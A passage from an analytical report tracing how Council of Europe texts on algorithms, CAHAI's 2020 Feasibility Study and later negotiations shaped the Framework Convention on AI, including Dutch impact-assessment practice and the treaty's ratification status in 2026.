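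The final text reflects several of the T-PD's smaller points. It mentions the risk of using data out of context, allows for sector-by-sector consultations, and calls for companies to guard against illegal access by their own staff as well as outsiders. Despite the T-PD's objection, the passage on consent does not mention the other legal bases for processing personal data.

The change on trade secrets matters more for the court. Under the experts' draft, authorities were not to buy a system if secrecy prevented a meaningful impact assessment, which is close to the Commissioner's rule. The final text says only that secrecy should not prevent such an assessment, and does not say what the buyer should do if it does. The T-PD had not asked for this change. The ministers strengthened the text elsewhere. They deleted a statement that many uses of algorithms have little potential to harm individuals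 and so create no corresponding duties, and made it clearer that states themselves must require that dangerous systems be refused.

ECNL welcomed most of the final text but complained that it did not make states' duties to consult civil society explicit enough, either in law-making or in impact assessments. The text recommends that states consult "all relevant stakeholders" on legislation and assess systems "consultatively". A court could claim to have assessed a system this way after speaking only to prosecutors and the company providing the system. Another paragraph suggests giving affected people "real decision-making power", but only "where appropriate".

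### What states have done

There is little direct evidence that governments have acted on the recommendation. Ukraine had it translated within a month, according to a message in the Internet Rights and Principles Coalition's mailing-list archive (2020), which at least meets the request to spread the text. The Commissioner's follow-up gives the best overview, but it reviews progress since *Unboxing AI* and cannot show which text prompted a given measure. It describes public registers of algorithms in Helsinki and Amsterdam, a British transparency standard and a Greek law on public bodies' use of AI. But the Commissioner found no member state that appeared to have consulted the public about buying or using a particular AI system, and most assessment schemes were voluntary and meant for companies.

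Her main success story was the Netherlands, which she called the first member state to require human rights impact assessments from public institutions that use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. That claim may have been premature. Her references include a motion in the Dutch parliament, which does not by itself create a legal duty, and the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022), which describes itself as a discussion and decision-making tool. Its four parts cover why an authority wants an algorithm, what goes into it, how the authority will use it and which fundamental rights it affects. Legal advisers and specialists in the field take part in all four, but interest groups and citizen panels take part in only one.

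The Government of the Netherlands' *FRAIA pilot report* (2024) recommends using the assessment beyond the pilot projects and explaining how it relates to the many other assessments that authorities have to make. It also suggests better coordination when several municipalities use the same algorithm, which could save them from repeating work.

Dutch experience also lends some support to the T-PD's objection to a high-risk threshold. DutchNews.nl (2024) reported on an audit of AI in Dutch government, where most systems were labelled "minimal risk". The article quoted a warning about "a drive not to classify AI systems as risky", because a higher classification would bring stricter EU rules. An authority that decides for itself whether a system is high-risk has the same incentive under the recommendation. According to NL Digital Government, the Dutch government has since simplified its assessment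 and aligned it with Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, which requires fundamental rights assessments for high-risk systems.

A separate Dutch self-test for discrimination by public bodies remains voluntary. Members of parliament wanted all public service providers to use it, as did a state commission set up after a scandal over childcare benefits, but the government decided not to require it, DutchNews.nl (2026) reported. The state has so far paid victims of that scandal more than €9 billion in compensation. In 2024 it set aside another €61 million for students whom its student grants agency had discriminated against by using an algorithm that disproportionately flagged those from areas with many migrants.

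## How CAHAI tested the texts for gaps and what it took from them

By 2020 European governments had plenty of advice on algorithms but little law, and CAHAI had to judge whether the existing texts were enough. A drafting group within the committee prepared the Feasibility Study. The full committee adopted it unanimously at an online meeting from 15 to 17 December 2020, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021). The study begins with an inventory of the Council of Europe's own work and a survey of other treaties and ethics guidelines. CAHAI then identified gaps, proposed principles to fill them and compared the legal forms a new framework could take.

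### From an inventory to a list of gaps

The inventory in chapter 4 covers much more than the five texts, including work on cybercrime, elections, sexism, education and youth policy, which CAHAI mostly listed without judging. The European Court of Human Rights had not yet decided a case on AI, and CAHAI knew of none pending. One of the closest cases was *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019). Prosecutors in a financial case had used statistical techniques to find evidence in a large mass of data, and the dispute was about the defence's access to that data.

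For chapter 5, CAHAI relied on two commissioned reports. In *Analysis of the International legally binding instruments* (2020), Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, studied binding treaties on data protection, health, democracy and justice. He identified the principles in existing treaties, worked out what each would mean for AI, and then looked for principles common to all four areas. Most of these treaties predate the current wave of AI, so he used soft law to fill in the detail in the second step. In his preliminary overview of justice, the only soft-law text was the CEPEJ Charter.

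Data protection has a dedicated treaty, Convention 108+, and health has the Oviedo Convention on biomedicine. Because democracy and justice have no such treaty, Mantelero had to start from general human rights and could propose fewer specific rules. A new treaty could therefore add the most in those two areas.

Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena reviewed 116 documents on ethical AI, mainly from Europe, North America and Asia. The documents agreed on general principles but often disagreed sharply about how to apply them. Transparency was the most common principle, for example, but it was unclear whether a company should publish its source code, open its training data to auditors or do something else. Only a little over half of the documents mentioned respect for human rights. CAHAI accepted the review's general findings, including that soft law cannot replace mandatory rules.

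CAHAI also asked governments what they had done about AI in their own countries. Thirty member states had AI strategies or policies, but only four had adopted legal frameworks for specific AI systems, such as self-driving cars.

CAHAI concluded that there was "no legal vacuum", since human rights law already applies to AI, but that the law had several gaps. One was that existing rights are often too general. The right to a fair trial, for example, could include a specific right to examine and challenge evidence produced by an AI system. Without such a rule, one judge might read it into the general right and another might not. Another gap was that discrimination law protects people only on certain grounds. If an online shop found that users of a particular web browser were willing to pay more, it could charge them more without breaking that law.

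Another gap was that no law explicitly secured principles such as human oversight, technical robustness and transparency. CAHAI argued that other rights depend on these principles, because people who cannot find out how a system reached a decision cannot tell whether it discriminated against them. The committee also wanted developers and users of AI to be suitably qualified and to make sure their systems work. It compared AI with medicine, where society expects a treatment to cure the patient without undue harm. Police facial recognition should likewise identify people accurately, and about equally well across races.

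Existing law also did too little to address harm to society as a whole. Someone whose rights an AI system violates can often sue, but it is harder to find a claimant when a system distorts an election or weakens the courts. CAHAI therefore called for public oversight of systems that create such risks. Its last main complaint was that soft law depends on voluntary compliance.

This analysis is thinner than its conclusions suggest. It is eight paragraphs long, with footnotes that criticise Convention 108+ in some detail, but it does not examine the Manipulation Declaration, *Unboxing AI* or the Algorithmic Systems Recommendation at all. CAHAI's case against soft law drew heavily on the review of ethics guidelines, some of which companies had written for themselves. A recommendation from 47 governments, with a request to report on progress, is a more serious commitment than such guidelines.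 The Algorithmic Systems Recommendation was also only eight months old, so there had been little time to see whether it worked. But nobody could enforce it, which was enough to support CAHAI's main point.

The Council of Europe reports that the Netherlands, Sweden and Israel said the gap analysis was not clear enough and asked for a more thorough one. Canada wanted a closer look at how current law deals with each risk. Switzerland thought the chapter showed the gaps reasonably well for its length.

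### Tracing what CAHAI took

Chapter 7 of the study sets out nine principles, from human dignity to the rule of law, each with proposed rights for individuals and duties for states. Many resemble parts of the earlier texts, but that alone does not prove that CAHAI took them from there, because much of the same advice was circulating in the EU, the UN and elsewhere. The footnotes are better evidence of what CAHAI borrowed, although they show only the sources it chose to credit.

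CAHAI drew most clearly on the Algorithmic Systems Recommendation. It quoted the recommendation's definition of algorithmic systems and cited its advice that public and private organisations carry out human rights impact assessments. CAHAI also suggested that a new convention could build on the recommendation, which it did not suggest for the other three soft-law texts.

CAHAI took fair-trial safeguards from the CEPEJ Charter, including equality of arms, explainable data processing and outside audits, and proposed them as duties for states. The Charter expressed the "most extreme reservations" about profiling individuals in criminal cases, but CAHAI did not propose prohibiting it. Its proposals would therefore have left courts freer than the Charter did to score defendants' risk of reoffending.

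CAHAI urged states to implement Convention 108+ and proposed protecting all the rights it contains. It also proposed a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions, even when the system uses no personal data. CAHAI credited two other ideas to the T-PD's 2019 guidelines on AI, which are separate from the five texts: the right to know that one is dealing with a machine, and the use of public procurement to demand fairness, accountability and transparency.

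CAHAI probably drew on *Unboxing AI* more than it acknowledged. It summarised the paper in the inventory and later cited it on oversight bodies that report to parliament. But in one passage on procurement, CAHAI closely followed the Commissioner's rule against buying a system when trade secrecy obstructs the impact assessment, without citing her. The ministers had dropped a similar rule from the Algorithmic Systems Recommendation only months earlier, so that recommendation is an unlikely source. CAHAI did not include the rule in its list of key obligations.

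The evidence of influence on CAHAI is weakest for the Manipulation Declaration. CAHAI named "AI-enabled covert manipulation of individuals" as a possible "red line", meaning a use that states might ban or suspend. It also proposed that people should be free from deception and manipulation in elections. Both ideas fit the declaration, but CAHAI did not cite it for either. The declaration may have influenced CAHAI, or the delegates may have been responding to news about political advertising.

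In a footnote, CAHAI attributed the nine principles as a whole to Ienca and Vayena's review and its own discussions. It shared the ministers' precautionary approach but referred readers to a European Commission paper from 2000 for background. It also noted that its risk-based approach matched the one in the EU's 2020 White Paper on AI. The five texts therefore supplied many of the details, but CAHAI did not credit them with the overall structure.

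### Choosing a legal form

CAHAI compared several ways to fill the gaps. The most legally ambitious was an additional protocol adding new rights to the ECHR. People could rely on these rights without waiting for the Strasbourg court to interpret an existing right more broadly in a suitable case. But a protocol would be poorly suited to detailed requirements, such as how to test a system. It would also bind only the states that ratified it and bring technical disputes to a court that was already overloaded.

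A less drastic option was to amend an existing treaty. If states extended Convention 108+ to cover AI more fully, national data protection authorities could help enforce the new rules, and states would not need to build a new system of supervision. However, the convention focuses on personal data, so many of the problems CAHAI had found would fall outside it. States had also only just finished modernising it in 2018 and might not want to start again. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime was even narrower. CAHAI considered combining an ECHR protocol with changes to existing treaties, but thought this would take too long for such a fast-moving technology.

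A new treaty could cover every sector and be open to countries outside Europe. CAHAI distinguished two legally binding forms. An ordinary convention typically creates specific rights and obligations. It offers more protection than a framework convention, but governments might refuse to join if the rules were too rigid, and strict rules could also hold back useful research. A framework convention sets broad principles and leaves each state to put them into national law, so a person usually cannot rely on it directly. It is easier for states to accept, and they can add detailed protocols later. With either form, a state can vote for the treaty and sign it but never ratify it.

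Soft law alone was the quickest option and the easiest to revise. CAHAI valued soft law as a supplement, such as sector guidelines or a common method for impact assessments. But it considered voluntary rules insufficient on their own because they lack effective enforcement and states have a duty under the ECHR to protect people's rights.

The drafting group had already reached much the same view at its meeting on 15 and 16 October. Some members wanted the study to list the options without favouring one, while others replied that a list alone would give the full committee no guidance. The group agreed that the best way forward appeared to be a binding convention or framework convention, with soft law for particular topics, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2020).

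On 22 October the Parliamentary Assembly adopted seven reports on AI, covering democratic governance, policing and criminal justice, discrimination, neurotechnology, health care, labour markets and self-driving vehicles. With the report on democratic governance, it called on the Committee of Ministers to support a "legally binding instrument", possibly a convention. The Assembly wanted the instrument to cover the whole life of an AI system, address everyone involved and include ways to ensure that states implement it. CAHAI quoted this call in its study. The drafting group had met a week before the call, so its preference for a treaty cannot have started there. But the Assembly's committee had issued its report in September, and the delegates may have known about it.

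In December the full committee was more divided. The Council of Europe records that Belgium, Germany, Hungary, Poland and Russia (then still a member) supported a binding instrument, possibly with soft law alongside it. The Netherlands, Sweden, Canada and Israel wanted the study to present the options without recommending one. Japan urged careful thought before further steps towards a binding text. The T-PD's representative supported a separate instrument on AI, which weakened the case for amending the data protection treaty instead.

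The Dutch delegation made the best case for waiting. It argued that a rule's legal status does not determine how well it works, and that binding law is not always the best solution. It said a bottom-up approach would let governments learn which rules they needed and whether these should apply to one sector or to all. This would also reduce the risk of rules that overlap, contradict each other or soon become outdated. Germany replied that rules need legal certainty to be effective. The Dutch point about learning is good, but it is a stronger argument against a detailed convention than against a framework convention, which leaves most details for later.

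CAHAI compromised by softening the wording. It wrote that a suitable framework "will likely consist of a combination of binding and non-binding legal instruments". It invited the ministers to let it develop the elements of such a framework, which "could include a binding legal instrument". Every delegation could accept this wording, including those that did not want a treaty.

### What survived into the treaty

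CAHAI was more definite a year later. Its final proposals of December 2021 recommended a binding instrument that would apply across sectors, with further binding or non-binding texts for particular areas. It kept the risk-based approach, the right to know that one is dealing with an AI system, and the possibility of bans or moratoriums. It singled out two uses for possible bans or moratoriums: social scoring that decides who gets essential services, and biometric systems that could lead to mass surveillance. It thought the method for assessing effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law did not need to be in the binding text.

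A new body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, then negotiated the Framework Convention on AI. The Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September (Council of Europe, 2024). Several of the earlier ideas are still recognisable in it, often in a weaker form.

| Subject | Earlier texts | Feasibility Study | Framework Convention on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
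| Knowing that one is dealing with a machine | The T-PD guidelines recommend it | A right, in particular where confusion could affect human dignity | States "seek to ensure" that people know, as appropriate for the context (Article 15) |
| Challenging a decision | The Algorithmic Systems Recommendation covers decisions that a system took or aided | A right to contest decisions that a system made or informed, with review by a person | Affected people should have enough information to contest decisions that a system made or "substantially informed" (Article 14) |
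| Assessing risks | *Unboxing AI* and the Algorithmic Systems Recommendation call for human rights impact assessments | Assessments before and during use, perhaps with a common model | States must ensure repeated assessment and reduction of risks, but can choose the method (Article 16) |
| Unacceptable uses | Public authorities should refuse systems with serious risks that nobody can reduce | Possible bans, with mass surveillance and covert manipulation among the examples | Each state assesses whether it needs a ban or moratorium (Article 16) |
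| Trade secrets in procurement | *Unboxing AI* rules out a purchase if secrecy obstructs the assessment or its publication | The same rule, though not among the key obligations | No specific rule |

The provision on challenging decisions matters most for a defendant with a risk score. It omits the word "solely", which limits Article 9 of Convention 108+, so the rule could still apply when a judge signs the decision. But the defendant might have to show that the score "substantially" informed that decision. A judge could say that the score of 9 was only one of many factors, which would be hard for the defendant to disprove.

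The treaty requires states to apply its principles to public authorities and to private companies that act for them. For other companies, a state can either apply the same principles or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". A company that sells scoring software to a court could therefore face different rules from one that sells similar software to a bank. States do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect national security.

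The common assessment method came separately, in November 2024, when the Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted HUDERIA, which is used to assess the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The T-PD had complained that the draft Algorithmic Systems Recommendation had no assessment method. HUDERIA provides one, but states do not have to use it.

Wahl reported in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that 16 countries and the EU had signed the treaty by its first anniversary, and that five of those countries were outside the Council of Europe. North Macedonia signed on 8 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU ratified the treaty a week later, at a meeting of the ministers in Chișinău.

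According to Eunews, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect at least three months later. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, with entries up to Albania's signature on 15 June 2026, lists no date on which the treaty takes effect for the EU. It would list one if enough others had ratified, so the treaty was still not in force in mid-June, more than two years after its adoption.
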